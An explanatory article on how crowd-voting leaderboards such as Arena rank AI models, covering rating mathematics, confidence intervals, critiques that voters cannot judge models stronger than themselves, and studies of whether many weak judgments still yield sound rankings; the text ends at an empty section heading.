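# The limits of crowd voting for ranking AI models more capable than the voters

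## How crowd voting ranks AI models, and where the doubt begins

Crowd voting ranks AI models by having members of the public compare two answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer, without knowing which model wrote which. A statistical procedure turns a large number of these votes into one score per model and ranks the models by score. The best-known ranking of this kind is on Arena, a website that began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena.

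Crowd voting suits requests that conventional tests handle badly. Most benchmarks are fixed sets of questions with known answers, which a program can mark, but there is no answer key for a wedding speech or for advice about a difficult colleague. Fixed questions can also leak into models' training data, as Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Chatbot Arena*, the paper that sets out the platform's design. Users, by contrast, keep supplying new questions. But the ranking depends on what users happen to ask and on which differences between answers they can detect, and both have come into question as the models have improved.

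### From prompt to vote

A user types a prompt, which can be any question or instruction. Arena passes it to two models and shows their answers side by side without names. The user can continue the conversation with both models before voting for one of them, for "tie" or for "both are bad". The site reveals the names right after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the rankings.

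Each such choice is a pairwise vote, and many votes added together form the crowd preference. Chiang and colleagues preferred comparisons to marks out of ten because they saw no practical way to get thousands of strangers to mark by the same standard. The voters are self-selected, since they are unpaid and LMArena told them in 2025 that they need not vote if unsure. Chiang and colleagues expected them to be mainly hobbyists and researchers keen to try the latest models, and warned that the voters and their prompts might be unrepresentative.

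Since May 2026 the rankings have also included votes from ordinary one-model chats, 10% of which Arena turns into battles between two randomly chosen models. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), these battles come with more context and tend to involve longer and harder prompts. Arena also found that the votes are biased towards the left-hand answer and towards models from the same company as the one used earlier in the chat. It added terms to its calculation to correct for both biases, much as its "style control" does for length and formatting.

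### From votes to ratings

Arena's first leaderboard used the Elo system from chess. After every battle, each model's rating moved in proportion to the gap between the actual and expected results, so recent battles weighed more than old ones. That makes sense for chess players, whose skill changes, but a released AI model mostly stays the same, and the platform has the complete record of votes. *Chatbot Arena*, a December 2023 update from LMSYS, explains that the research group behind the site switched to the Bradley-Terry model for these reasons. This method uses all the votes at once, regardless of order, and finds the ratings that make the observed results most probable.

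The model ties ratings to votes through one formula. If model A has the rating Ra and model B the rating Rb, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(Ra − Rb)/400))

The number 400 only sets the scale, so every additional 400 points of difference multiplies the odds of winning by ten. Three example gaps illustrate this.

- With a gap of 0 points, the exponent is zero and the probability is 1/2, or 50%.
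- With a gap of 26 points, the odds are about 1.16 to 1 and the better-rated model wins about 54% of the time. This was the distance between first and tenth place on the text leaderboard that Arena (2026) published on 22 November.
- With a gap of 133 points, the odds are about 2.15 to 1 and the probability is about 68%. In December 2023 roughly this distance lay between GPT-4-Turbo, then OpenAI's best model, and Starling-LM-7B, a small open model.

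LMSYS counted each tie as half a win and half a loss, so a win rate of 54% can describe 100 battles with 44 wins, 36 losses and 20 ties. Unlike an abstention, a tie adjusts the ratings of both models, as Tang, Zhang and colleagues note in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025). Under the LMSYS rule, a tie between a higher-rated model and a lower-rated one brings their ratings closer together.

The formula links every model to every other, so it can rank two models that voters have never compared directly. If A is rated 100 points above B, and B 100 points above C, the formula predicts that A will beat C about 76% of the time. But each model gets only one rating. If a model excels at contract law but writes dull jokes, its rating depends on how many users ask about contracts and how many ask for jokes.

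The formula uses only the difference between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would change no prediction. A score of 1,500 therefore does not stand for any particular level of skill, and ratings from different leaderboards cannot be compared. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was rated 1,654 on the web development board in June 2026 and 1,504 on the text board in November, but this does not show that it builds websites better than it writes. A model's rank also depends on which models it competes against. The open model Vicuna-13B led the first leaderboard in May 2023 but was 393rd of 427 in November 2026.

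### What a confidence interval covers

A rating is an estimate from a sample of votes, and another sample would have given a slightly different number, so Arena prints a margin beside each rating. LMArena's published ranking code computes these margins at the 95% level, meaning that if the sampling were repeated many times, about 95 in 100 such intervals would contain the rating that unlimited similar votes would produce. More votes make the interval narrower. One snapshot of the leaderboard listed a new model at 1,526 ± 10 on 4,273 votes and an established one at 1,503 ± 3 on 84,375.

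Since November 2025 Arena has also shown a "rank spread", the best and worst places that the intervals allow. A model's best possible place is one plus the number of rivals whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst is one plus the number of rivals whose interval reaches above the bottom of its own. The model at 1,526 ± 10 could be as low as 1,516, and two rivals had intervals that reached above that score, so its spread ran from first to third. Arena treats two models as tied when their spreads overlap.

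These intervals measure only sampling error. With enough votes, even a gap of three or four points becomes statistically secure, meaning that more votes of the same kind would very probably confirm it. The width of the interval does not indicate whether the preferred model gave better answers. If voters consistently overlook a certain kind of mistake, more votes from the same people will give a more precise estimate of a preference that ignores the mistake.

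### From a Berkeley project to a company

*Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), the post that launched the site, ranked nine models on about 4,700 votes. The models were open, and volunteers and universities had largely built them on each other's work. By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes, 77% of them in English, from 90,000 users, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were supplying their models.

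The project became a company in 2025 and raised $100 million in seed funding. That September it began selling evaluations to AI laboratories and other businesses, so its customers now include developers whose models it ranks. It took the name Arena in January 2026, and by June its revenue had reached an annual rate of $100 million, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. Its chief executive, Angelopoulos, wrote in *$100M in eight months* that Arena then had more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million visitors a month. Any single leaderboard uses far fewer votes, and the text leaderboard of 22 November 2026 used 9,241,799.

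Arena now runs separate leaderboards for different kinds of work. On the web development board, users ask for a website and vote on which of two anonymous models built the better one. By 19 June, the board had 391,241 votes on 90 models (Arena, 2026). Agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps using tools, have had their own board since June 2026. For that board, Arena looks at both preference votes and what users do during real work sessions, such as whether they download the resulting file, object, or have to try again.

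### Two conditions that raise the doubt

Two different things can stop votes from separating strong models. One lies in the prompts and the other in the voters.

A prompt is saturated when every model under comparison answers it acceptably, so the substance of the answers gives no reason to prefer one. Chiang and colleagues saw this early when they compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b-chat, a much weaker open model from Meta, on 30 prompts from each of several topics. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on programming games in Python, 58.3% on travel itineraries and 53.3% on film recommendations. The two models were close to interchangeable on film recommendations, where GPT-4 won 16 of 30 comparisons, a result that chance could easily produce. A third model, GPT-4-Turbo, judged all these comparisons, so the limits of human voters cannot explain the result.

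The other condition concerns the detection rate, which is the probability that a voter picks the better answer when one really is better. Chiang and colleagues also gathered some evidence on this by asking graduate students to relabel a sample of 160 battles after checking the answers with a search engine, which took three to five minutes a battle. Ordinary voters agreed with these experts 73% to 83% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the shortfall to voters who made mistakes or missed factual errors. The battles set GPT-4-Turbo against clearly weaker models, so the better answer ought to have been easy to spot. In July, Arena (2026) launched a leaderboard that treats preference and accuracy as separate quantities and takes account of both.

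A simple calculation shows why the two conditions must be treated separately. Suppose model A gives the better answer whenever a prompt allows for one, and voters who see no difference split evenly.

| | Saturated prompts | Detection rate on the rest | A's share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy prompts, able voters | 90% | 90% | 54% |
| Hard prompts, struggling voters | 0% | 54% | 54% |

Both crowds would put A about 26 to 28 points ahead, and nobody could tell from the ratings which crowd had voted, but the remedies differ. With easy prompts and able voters, removing the saturated prompts would raise A's share to 90%, a gap of about 380 points, while perfect voters would raise it only to 55%. With hard prompts and struggling voters, there are no saturated prompts to remove, and progress depends on voters with more time, more expertise or better tools. A research field called scalable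 oversight studies how people can supervise work they cannot fully judge unaided.

The remedies can also conflict. Using harder prompts to fix saturation brings out larger real differences between the models, but it may lower the detection rate, because often fewer voters can recognise the better answer to a harder prompt.

Capability varies from task to task, so a model counts here as more capable than a voter at a task if it does that task better than the voter could. The same model may far exceed a voter in tax law, match them in cookery and know less than they do about their own family. The comparison hardly applies to matters of taste. A voter who finds one poem more moving than another has made no error that an expert could correct, and the leaderboard is meant to measure such preferences.

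People can sometimes judge work they could not do themselves. Diners who cannot cook can tell a good meal from a bad one, and someone who cannot program can see whether a website loads. Judging is harder when a reader who could not have written an answer also cannot tell how good it is, as with a legal argument that rests on an overruled case. It is hard to say in advance how often this happens on Arena. LMArena has stressed that its users include specialists who vote on prompts from their own fields, and they may judge well. But many other users presumably ask a question because they do not know the answer.

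Views on crowd voting fall into roughly three groups. Some hold that votes stop tracking capability once models become more capable than the voters, so the top rankings come to reflect style more than substance. Defenders of the rankings answer that a judgment slightly better than chance is still evidence, and that millions of such judgments can produce a sound ranking. Others would keep human judges but have them assess responses to harder prompts and finished pieces of work whose success they can see for themselves.

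## The view that votes stop tracking capability once models outgrow the voters

On this view, crowd votes measured capability well while voters could spot the weaker model's mistakes, but the votes have become less informative as the models have improved. The software engineer Sean Goedecke argued this in *Why are model arena leaderboards dominated by slop?* in spring 2025.

### Goedecke's argument

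Goedecke set out to explain why Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models did poorly on the leaderboard even though many people considered them the best available for most of 2024. His main explanation is that once models are good enough, people become poor judges of the content of their answers. People could easily tell that GPT-4 was stronger than GPT-3.5, because it solved harder problems and got confused less often. He thinks comparing two models at or above GPT-4's level is much harder.

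Goedecke compared the problem to conversation. When people talk to someone less clever than themselves, they notice the missed points and contradictions. Someone cleverer may confuse them, but so may someone talking nonsense, and a clever speaker who explains things well won't confuse them at all. He placed GPT-3.5 below most of the people who talked to it and GPT-4 at about their level. If GPT-4.5 was above them, he doubted they would know immediately.

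Goedecke's example comes from the leaderboard site. He asked about the policies of Lord Cornwallis, an eighteenth-century governor-general in British-ruled India, and received two long, detailed answers that broadly agreed but gave different weight to two points. One was that Cornwallis wanted a class of Indian landowners to act as middlemen and secure British control of the countryside. The other was that he wanted to prevent an Indian-born class from directly influencing the British administration. Goedecke did not know which point mattered more, so he could not say which answer was better.

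Goedecke argues that voters who can't tell which model is more capable give too much weight to style. Longer answers seem better to them because they contain more facts, and a chatty tone and emojis win votes. His main example is a version of Meta's Llama 4 tuned for chat, which reached second place. Style sways people less when they use a model for real work, because someone debugging a program soon finds out which model fixes it. That would explain how a model could be popular with users and still lose votes.

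Goedecke later wrote in *Why it takes months to tell if new AI models are good* that he, too, needed a long time to judge a model. The first reaction to GPT-5 was negative, but after three months he had decided that it was very strong at agentic work and that its coding version solved more of his hard problems than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. His experience suggests that a single answer is weak evidence about a strong model. Since he could tell eventually, the difficulty may lie more in how little voters see before voting than in any fixed limit on what people can judge.

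### Surge AI's charge that voters do not check

Surge AI blames voters' lack of effort. It says they skim two answers for about two seconds and click on the one they like: "They're not fact-checking. They're not even trying." The company gives two examples of false answers that won. One placed a line from *The Wizard of Oz* at Dorothy's first sight of the Emerald City, but she says it on arriving in Oz. The other treated a 9-inch round cake pan as equal in size to a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, although their areas are about 64 and 117 square inches. Surge AI also reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them.

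Surge AI sells expert evaluation and training data, an alternative to crowd voting. In 2026 it launched a rival leaderboard, Antidote, whose specialist raters open the citations, run the code and may spend hours on one response. The company gives no timing data to support its "two seconds" figure. Its commercial interest does not make its examples false, and anyone can check the one about cake pans, but hand-picked examples cannot show how common such votes are.

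Carelessness is also a different fault from the one Goedecke describes. In the Hacker News discussion of Surge AI's essay *LMArena is a cancer on AI*, one commenter argued that unpaid voters could judge the answers if they made the slightest effort. Another pointed out that voters could settle the Dorothy question by watching the first half-hour of the film, and the one about cake pans by using craft paper. A third said he deliberately asks about niche subjects he knows well so that he can easily spot mistakes, and assumed that others do the same.

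Careless voters would have misjudged GPT-3.5 too, but their votes can become less informative over time if mistakes take more and more effort to find. An early model might contradict itself in the second sentence, where even a skimming reader would notice. The mistakes are much harder to catch in one of Surge AI's Antidote examples, where a model gave advice on "repairing" dopamine receptors and cited a study for every claim, with links to real pages in PubMed, a database of medical research. Raters with expertise in pharmacology and neuroscience opened the links and found that the studies had nothing to do with the claims. They also judged that some of the recommended treatments would make the problem worse, which an ordinary voter was unlikely to know.

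### Karpathy's poll

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, ran a small public test on 27 February 2025, the day OpenAI released GPT-4.5. OpenAI had used about ten times as much computing power to pretrain GPT-4.5 as it had for GPT-4. Karpathy expected gains in creativity, humour and general knowledge, but not in mathematics or code, because GPT-4.5 was not a reasoning model. According to his announcement, which Kowatek's *Industry observers say GPT-4.5 is an “odd” model, question its price* reproduces, he chose five amusing prompts and posted them as a thread on X. For each prompt, one post showed an image of the two unlabelled answers and the next held a poll asking which was better. He planned to name the models after eight hours.

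GPT-4 won four of the five polls, according to the figures in Investing.com's *GPT-4.5* (2025).

| Prompt | Share of votes for GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 mocks GPT-4, which replies | 56% |
| A stand-up routine criticising OpenAI | 43% |
| A new literary genre mixing cyberpunk, magic and ancient myth | 35% |
| A poem by a nostalgic retired search engine | 35% |
| The to-do list of a black hole with impostor syndrome | 36% |

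GPT-4.5's average share was 41%, which on Arena's scale would put it about 63 points behind the older model.

Karpathy was surprised, because he had preferred GPT-4.5's answer every time. AI News' *not much happened today* (2025) summarises his suggestion that "high-taste testers" might notice a depth of charm, creativity and humour that most voters missed. Some people who replied agreed, and one wrote that the voters had poor taste, according to TBPN Digest's *GPT-4.5 reviewed* (2025). In a post quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On GPT-4.5*, Karpathy also said he now feared that informal tests like his own were misleading, because they left too much room for confirmation bias and used too few samples. He concluded that he did not really know how good the current models were.

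The small sample is a serious problem because voters judged only five pairs of answers, however many people voted. If each model had an even chance of writing the more popular answer to any prompt, GPT-4 would still win at least four out of five about 19% of the time.

The results also do not look like those of voters who saw no difference between the answers. Such voters would have split roughly evenly, unless something other than quality swayed them. On three of the prompts, nearly two-thirds chose the same answer, so they were responding to something. They may have been swayed by a superficial feature that Karpathy saw through, or they may have found GPT-4's jokes funnier. Jokes have no answer key, so Karpathy's own preference does not show that the voters were wrong.

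Other readers saw little difference in quality between the answers. Mowshowitz agreed with the majority on all but one pair, but said that in the three cases where he chose GPT-4, he thought both answers were bad. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *On GPT-4.5* found the answers in each pair strikingly similar and bad in much the same way. The commenter saw the appeal to taste as an admission of defeat, since nobody had needed taste to see what earlier models did better. But another commenter there said that some further examples had reversed his preference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, a later relative of GPT-4, once he looked more closely. He expected improvements in writing to become harder to notice as models got better, because readers would need ever more care to appreciate them.

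*Introducing GPT-4.5* reports that OpenAI's testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o in 56.8%, 63.2% and 57.0% of cases in three comparisons. Mowshowitz wanted to see the results with an "about the same" button, or without the questions that GPT-4o already answered about as well as possible. These changes would help to separate the effect of such questions from that of poor judgment, which the poll on X could not do.

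VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o* reported that early results were also split for the next major model, GPT-5, in a public blind test of its non-reasoning mode against GPT-4o. Paid evaluators at Surge AI slightly preferred GPT-4o, and they had to write down reasons for their judgments on matters such as tone, so people can evidently favour an older model without being careless.

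### The argument in six premises

Goedecke and Surge AI do not set out their reasoning formally, but the view needs something like the following premises.

1. Voters can usually pick the better answer when the models are less capable than they are. (Empirical.)
2. The strongest models are now more capable than most voters on a large share of the prompts that voters submit. (Empirical.)
3. On those prompts, the strongest models still differ from one another in the substance of their answers. (Empirical.)
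4. When both models are more capable than the voter, the voter picks the better answer only about half the time, no more often than by guessing. (Empirical.)
5. Voters who see no difference in substance do not split evenly. They have a residual preference, a leaning towards features such as length, layout or tone. (Empirical.)
6. The ratings contain no information about the quality of answers beyond what the votes supply. (True by construction, since the ratings are calculated from the votes. Style control adds data on length and formatting, but none on correctness.)

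If all six hold, the gaps between the strongest models reflect residual preference and say little about capability.

A ranking could go wrong even if voters sometimes notice quality. Suppose model A always gives the better answer and voters notice this in a fraction n of battles. In the other battles, 55% of voters choose model B because its answers are longer and better laid out. A's share of the votes is then n + 0.45 × (1 − n).

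| Battles in which voters notice that A is better | A's share of votes | A's lead in rating points |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 78% | 220 |
| 20% | 56% | 42 |
| 9% | 50% | 0 |
| 4% | 47% | −19 |

Voters have the same mild preference for long answers in every row. This preference makes little difference when they often notice the real gap in quality, but it puts the worse model ahead when they notice the gap in fewer than one battle in eleven.

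Premise 1 is less secure than Goedecke suggests. Karpathy remembered a hackathon where people searched for prompts that showed GPT-4 beating GPT-3.5. He said clear-cut examples were hard to find because "everything was just a little bit better but in a diffuse way". Nathan Labenz, also quoted by Mowshowitz, recalled that GPT-4 won only about 70% of its comparisons with GPT-3.5. But one of the LessWrong commenters had found plenty of puzzle-like questions that GPT-4 answered correctly and GPT-3.5 failed. These recollections are compatible if the difference was obvious on carefully chosen prompts and slight on ordinary ones. If so, the choice of prompt already mattered a great deal in 2023, when most voters could supposedly still judge.

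Premise 2 has become easier to accept since Goedecke wrote. Most of the disagreement is about premises 3 and 4, and the anecdotes do not settle either.

### Incompetent judges or equal answers

Goedecke's indecision over Cornwallis fits premise 4 if one answer was better and he lacked the knowledge to see it. But he would have been just as unsure if the two answers were equally good, and a historian of British India might have hesitated too. Each answer may also have suited a different reader. Mowshowitz similarly argues that a big enough gap in intelligence between models would settle every comparison, but that current models are close enough that often neither is better overall.

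To separate these explanations, researchers need pairs of answers whose quality is known from some other source. They could insert a factual error into one of two otherwise equal answers, or ask several historians to judge the Cornwallis pair independently. If the historians agreed on a winner and ordinary voters split evenly, the voters would have missed a real difference. If the historians also split, the answers were probably about equally good.

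People can judge some answers they could not have written, just as diners who cannot cook can judge a meal. But Premise 4 also assumes that people lose both abilities at about the same point. In another of Surge AI's examples, a user asked how to turn $1,200 into $12 billion in five years. The winning answer was a five-year plan with sample portfolios. The losing answer was that this was impossible because it would take a ten-million-fold return. The voter could have chosen correctly without financial training, because the losing answer included the calculation.

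Seeing two answers together can make judging easier still. When they contradict each other, as they did over the cake pans, the voter knows which point to check. The comparison doesn't help when both answers make the same mistake, or when they agree on the facts and differ in emphasis, as with Cornwallis. The detection rate therefore probably varies widely by type of question.

### What the view predicts

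If the view is right, ratings of top models should show compression, meaning that the gaps between them are small compared with the same models' differences on other measures of capability. A suitable comparison is a capability index, which combines many benchmarks with checkable answers into one scale. If the models also bunched together on the index, premise 3 would be doubtful, because the models might have become about equally good. Compression alone would not prove that voters are poor judges, since saturated prompts would cause it too.

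On this view, ratings should bunch most where answers are hardest to check. Users can see whether a website works but can't easily tell whether a summary of colonial land policy is sound, so ratings should spread out more for websites than for specialist history. If saturation is the cause instead, ratings should bunch most on easy requests such as film recommendations. A fair test would need to record both how hard each prompt is to answer and how hard its answers are to check.

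Style should also explain a growing share of the differences that remain. Researchers could calculate ratings with and without style control for successive generations of models and see whether the adjustment removes a larger part of the gaps each time. The absolute effect of style might still shrink, because companies can copy each other's formatting. If the gaps between the top models stayed just as wide after the adjustment, voters would have to be responding to something else, possibly substance.

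## The view that many weak judgments still add up to a sound ranking

Defenders of crowd rankings can accept that most people struggle to compare two strong models, because a large number of votes will still put the models in the right order if the average voter does slightly better than guessing. Sceptics think voters pick the better of two strong answers about half the time, so the dispute is over a few percentage points. A crowd that is right 52% of the time and one that is right 49% of the time will produce opposite rankings.

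### How small advantages add up

The French mathematician Condorcet gave the argument its classic form in 1785. His theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains it, concerns a group that chooses between a right and a wrong option by majority vote. It assumes that every voter has the same probability, above one half, of choosing correctly, and that errors are independent, so one voter's mistake does not make another's more likely. Under these assumptions, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and the probability approaches 100%.

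Suppose model A is better than model B and each voter has a 52% chance of preferring A's answer. Out of 10,000 votes, A would receive 5,200 on average. The standard error, which is the typical amount by which chance moves this total, is √(10,000 × 0.52 × 0.48) ≈ 50 votes. A tie is 200 votes, or four standard errors, below A's average, so B would come out ahead only about three times in 100,000.

Now suppose the voters share a preference for B's style, which lowers A's average to 49%. A's expected total is then 4,900 votes, two standard errors below a tie, and the crowd has about a 98% chance of ranking the worse model first.

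| Votes | Probability that A leads if voters average 52% | Probability that A leads if voters average 49% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66% | 42% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 99.997% | 2% |

Extra votes cancel out random mistakes but reinforce any mistake that voters share. If each voter has a 49% chance of picking the better of two models, a small poll would still get the order right fairly often by luck, but adding voters would make the wrong order more likely.

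A small drop in how often voters notice the better model's quality can reverse the ranking. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 55% of voters who see no difference in quality choose B because its answers are longer. A then gets 52% of the votes if voters notice its better quality in about 13% of battles, but 49% if they notice it in about 7%.

Confidence intervals do not reveal this problem. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) simulated judges who differed in how sensitive they were to quality, then fitted the standard Bradley-Terry model, which treats all judges alike. The model's 95% intervals contained the true scores less than 95% of the time. The shortfall grew with more comparisons because the intervals kept shrinking around a biased estimate.

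Xu and colleagues correct for this by using the votes themselves to estimate a weight for each judge, so that judges whose choices look random count for less. This suits a crowd with some careless voters, but it would not remove a bias that most voters share. The weight reflects how well a judge's choices fit the ranking that the votes produce, and the votes do not record which answers were correct. If most voters favoured long answers, the few who checked the facts could look unreliable.

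### Shared errors

Secret voting does not make errors independent, because voters who never communicate can still make the same mistake if they rely on the same misleading evidence or think about a problem in the same way, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Arena has one advantage over a jury. Jurors all hear the same witnesses, but Arena's voters mostly judge different answers to different prompts, so a misleading answer usually misleads only one person. However, the voters may share a taste for certain features, and a model that always writes in the same style can benefit from that taste across many battles.

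Shared influences do not always ruin a ranking. According to *Odds Law*, a 2026 paper on how groups solve problems reliably, majority voting still converges on the truth if shared influences never push voters' accuracy below one half. *Odds Law* (2026) also gives a formula for how much the correlation slows this down. If γ is the correlation between any two votes, then n votes settle the result about as precisely as

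n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten. A correlation of just 0.001 would reduce 10,000 votes to the equivalent of about 909, and a 52% share would then be only 1.2 standard errors above a tie. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, accordingly treats calculations that assume independence as a best case.

When AI models judge other models' answers, their judgments are strongly correlated. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten such judges provided only about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. But those judges all read the same pairs of answers, so the figure probably overstates the problem for Arena. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) examined a different kind of dependence in Arena's votes, between related models such as two versions from one company. Giving each model a single rating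 misstated the odds of one related model beating another, but correcting for this changed the overall ranking little because most votes compared unrelated models.

A more recent jury theorem described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy fits a leaderboard better than Condorcet's. It assumes only that circumstances help voters more often than they mislead them to the same degree. Larger groups are still more reliable, but their reliability levels off below 100%, because extra voters cannot correct the cases in which circumstances mislead nearly everyone. If each pair of models on a leaderboard is treated as a case, unlimited votes would put a pair in the right order when the average voter leans towards the better model, and in the wrong order otherwise. The accuracy of the top ranks therefore depends on how many of their pairs mislead the average voter.

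### The 2024 check against experts

The original Chatbot Arena paper offers early evidence that a crowd of fallible voters can rank models correctly. LMSYS had graduate students re-judge battles between GPT-4-Turbo and either GPT-3.5-Turbo or Llama-2-13b, a small open model from Meta. Newer models have surpassed all three, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

Arena users and two experts all favored GPT-4-Turbo overall. The users chose it 81% of the time against Llama-2-13b and 76% of the time against GPT-3.5-Turbo, while the experts chose it 83% to 89% of the time. On Arena's scale, the users' votes gave it leads of about 254 and 203 points, and the experts' votes would have given it leads of about 270 to 370. The voters' mistakes therefore shrank the measured gap without reversing it, as the aggregation argument predicts when errors are mostly random.

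The 73% to 83% agreement between users and experts is weaker evidence than it seems, because two people who both favour GPT-4-Turbo this strongly will often agree by chance. Excluding ties, that shared preference alone would make them agree in 67% to 75% of battles. In the Llama-2-13b battles, users and one of the experts agreed 72.8% of the time, slightly less than the 75% expected by chance. Users and experts agreed that GPT-4-Turbo was usually better, but they agreed much less about which battles were the exceptions.

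This is not necessarily a problem for defenders of the view, since a ranking depends only on the overall tendency of the judgments. But that tendency was easy to find because the models were far apart.

### Weak judges that recovered accuracy rankings

Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, tested the aggregation argument where the right order is known. They ranked between 10 and 27 models by accuracy on each of five benchmarks with answer keys. They then ranked the same models from pairwise choices by judges without access to the key. The judges were five language models: OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and o3, Microsoft's phi-4 and Google's gemma-3-27b-it.

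Remeli and Hardt removed the options from multiple-choice benchmark questions so that the models had to write out answers, which could differ in style as well as correctness. A judge saw two answers and chose the one it was more confident was correct. The Bradley-Terry model turned these choices into ratings. The table shows the results for gpt-oss-20b, the judge used in the main experiment.

| Benchmark | Content | Questions | Models ranked | Pairs of models in the wrong order |
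|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Difficult questions from many subjects | 492 | 12 | 6% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level problems | 126 | 10 | 9% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 1,318 | 27 | 7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Varied reasoning tasks | 4,583 | 13 | 8% |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 500 | 11 | 20% |

On the first four benchmarks, the Spearman rank correlation between the two rankings was above 0.9. This measure is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

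SimpleQA is the exception, and it comes closest to the situation of a voter who knows less than the models. On its own, gpt-oss-20b answered only 4.9% of the questions correctly, but its pairwise choices put about 80% of the model pairs in the right order. When it marked each answer right or wrong separately, it ordered only 62% of the pairs correctly, so comparing answers helped it use knowledge that it didn't use when marking them one at a time. Other weak judges did much worse.

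| Judge | Judge's own accuracy on SimpleQA | Agreement of its ranking with the accuracy ranking (Kendall's tau) |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 59.3% | 0.82 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.8% | 0.71 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.9% | 0.56 |
| gemma-3-27b-it | 9.6% | 0.24 |
| phi-4 | 4.5% | 0.16 |

Kendall's tau is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. All five judges scored above zero, as the aggregation argument predicts, but a random ordering of 11 models would match phi-4's result about one time in four. A weak judge can therefore recover a good ranking of stronger models, but not reliably. The judge's own score doesn't determine how well it ranks them either, since gemma-3-27b-it answered twice as many questions correctly as gpt-oss-20b but ranked the models much worse.

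### Why style made little difference

Remeli and Hardt also tested whether superficial preferences had distorted the rankings. They added terms to the Bradley-Terry model for an answer's length, headings, bold text and lists, much as Arena's style control does, and one for whether the answer came from the judge's own model family. These corrections slightly improved some rankings but changed little overall.

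That is surprising, because in about 58% of the comparisons both answers were right or both were wrong, so correctness could not decide between them. When Remeli and Hardt used only those comparisons, gpt-oss-20b's average tau fell from 0.80 to 0.68, which still indicates a fairly good ranking. The judge was evidently relying on something in the answers that correlated with accuracy.

Part of the explanation is a fault they call echo, in which a model gives its final answer and then repeats itself instead of stopping. They tested its effect on 500 pairs from BIG-Bench Hard, with o3 as the judge. The judge chose answer A 65% of the time when neither answer had the fault. Adding repetition to A lowered that share to 29%, and adding repetition to B raised it to 81%. When exactly one answer was correct, repetition had no clear effect.

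The judges could therefore use a visible symptom of weakness when they could not judge correctness. But the symptom was common only in some models. Echo appeared in 98% of the answers from Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, and in none from GPT-4o. Presumably, today's leading models rarely fail to stop, so this cue would help separate them from weak models but not from one another.

### Does the correlation hold at the top?

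Remeli and Hardt report no correlation for the top few models alone, and their overall figures do not show whether those models are in the right order. If a ranking of 12 models reversed the top four but placed the other eight correctly, the Spearman correlation would still be 0.93. Remeli and Hardt acknowledge that their measures treat mistakes at the top and the bottom alike.

The models also varied widely in ability. The initial pool for most of the benchmarks ranged from Qwen3-0.6B to Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On SimpleQA, the three weakest models ranked were 4% to 11% accurate, while the three strongest were 45% to 54% accurate. Remeli and Hardt had also dropped models whose accuracy was within one percentage point of another's. Restoring these on GSM8K increased the number of models from 27 to 41 and lowered tau only from 0.85 to 0.82, though the models still covered a very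 wide range of ability.

*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) shows why a wide range makes the task easier. In the study, language models compared school texts that teachers had already ranked by how easy they were to understand. Each model saw every pair in both orders. Google's small Gemma-3-4B gave the same answer both times for only 22% of pairs, compared with 78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano. Yet the two models' rankings matched the teachers' about equally well, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69.

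Gemma-3-4B was consistent on 46% of the pairs that were furthest apart and on only 9% of the closest ones. Its verdicts on the easy pairs were enough to place most texts roughly where they belonged, but it could not order the texts in the middle of the ranking. Brocai and Becker expect close pairs to matter more when a leaderboard compares top models of similar strength. There are no easy pairs among such models, and comparing them with much weaker ones does little to show which top model is better.

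### From model judges to human voters

Several other differences limit what *Correct Looks Better* can show about Arena. Its questions have right answers, while many of Arena's prompts do not. Its judges were language models instructed to look for correctness, whereas Arena's users vote for whichever answer they prefer. A person who knows that one answer is more accurate might still vote for the other because it is clearer or friendlier. Remeli and Hardt leave open whether their result extends to open-ended requests, and they did not test models trained specifically to win comparisons.

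Model judges are also imperfect substitutes for people. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) compared rankings by a model judge with Chatbot Arena's human ranking and found an average tau of 0.48, which means they put about a quarter of the model pairs in opposite orders. This does not show which ranking was right, but it does mean that evidence of model judges ranking well does not automatically apply to human voters.

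Direct comparisons between human votes and benchmarks are more relevant. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) compared the Arena ranking of 13 models with their average skill estimated from benchmarks, and found a Spearman correlation of 0.73. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RSI Arena*, found the same figure for ten models that AI agents had trained from a common starting point. People judged those models in blind comparisons at a conference and online. The model with the best score on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, came eighth in the human ranking.

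A correlation of 0.73 supports the defenders' claim that crowd votes contain information about capability, but model judges achieved much higher figures, above 0.9, on questions with right answers. Some of the difference may come from voters' mistakes, and some from people wanting things from a chatbot that benchmarks do not measure.

### Users as the authority on what helped them

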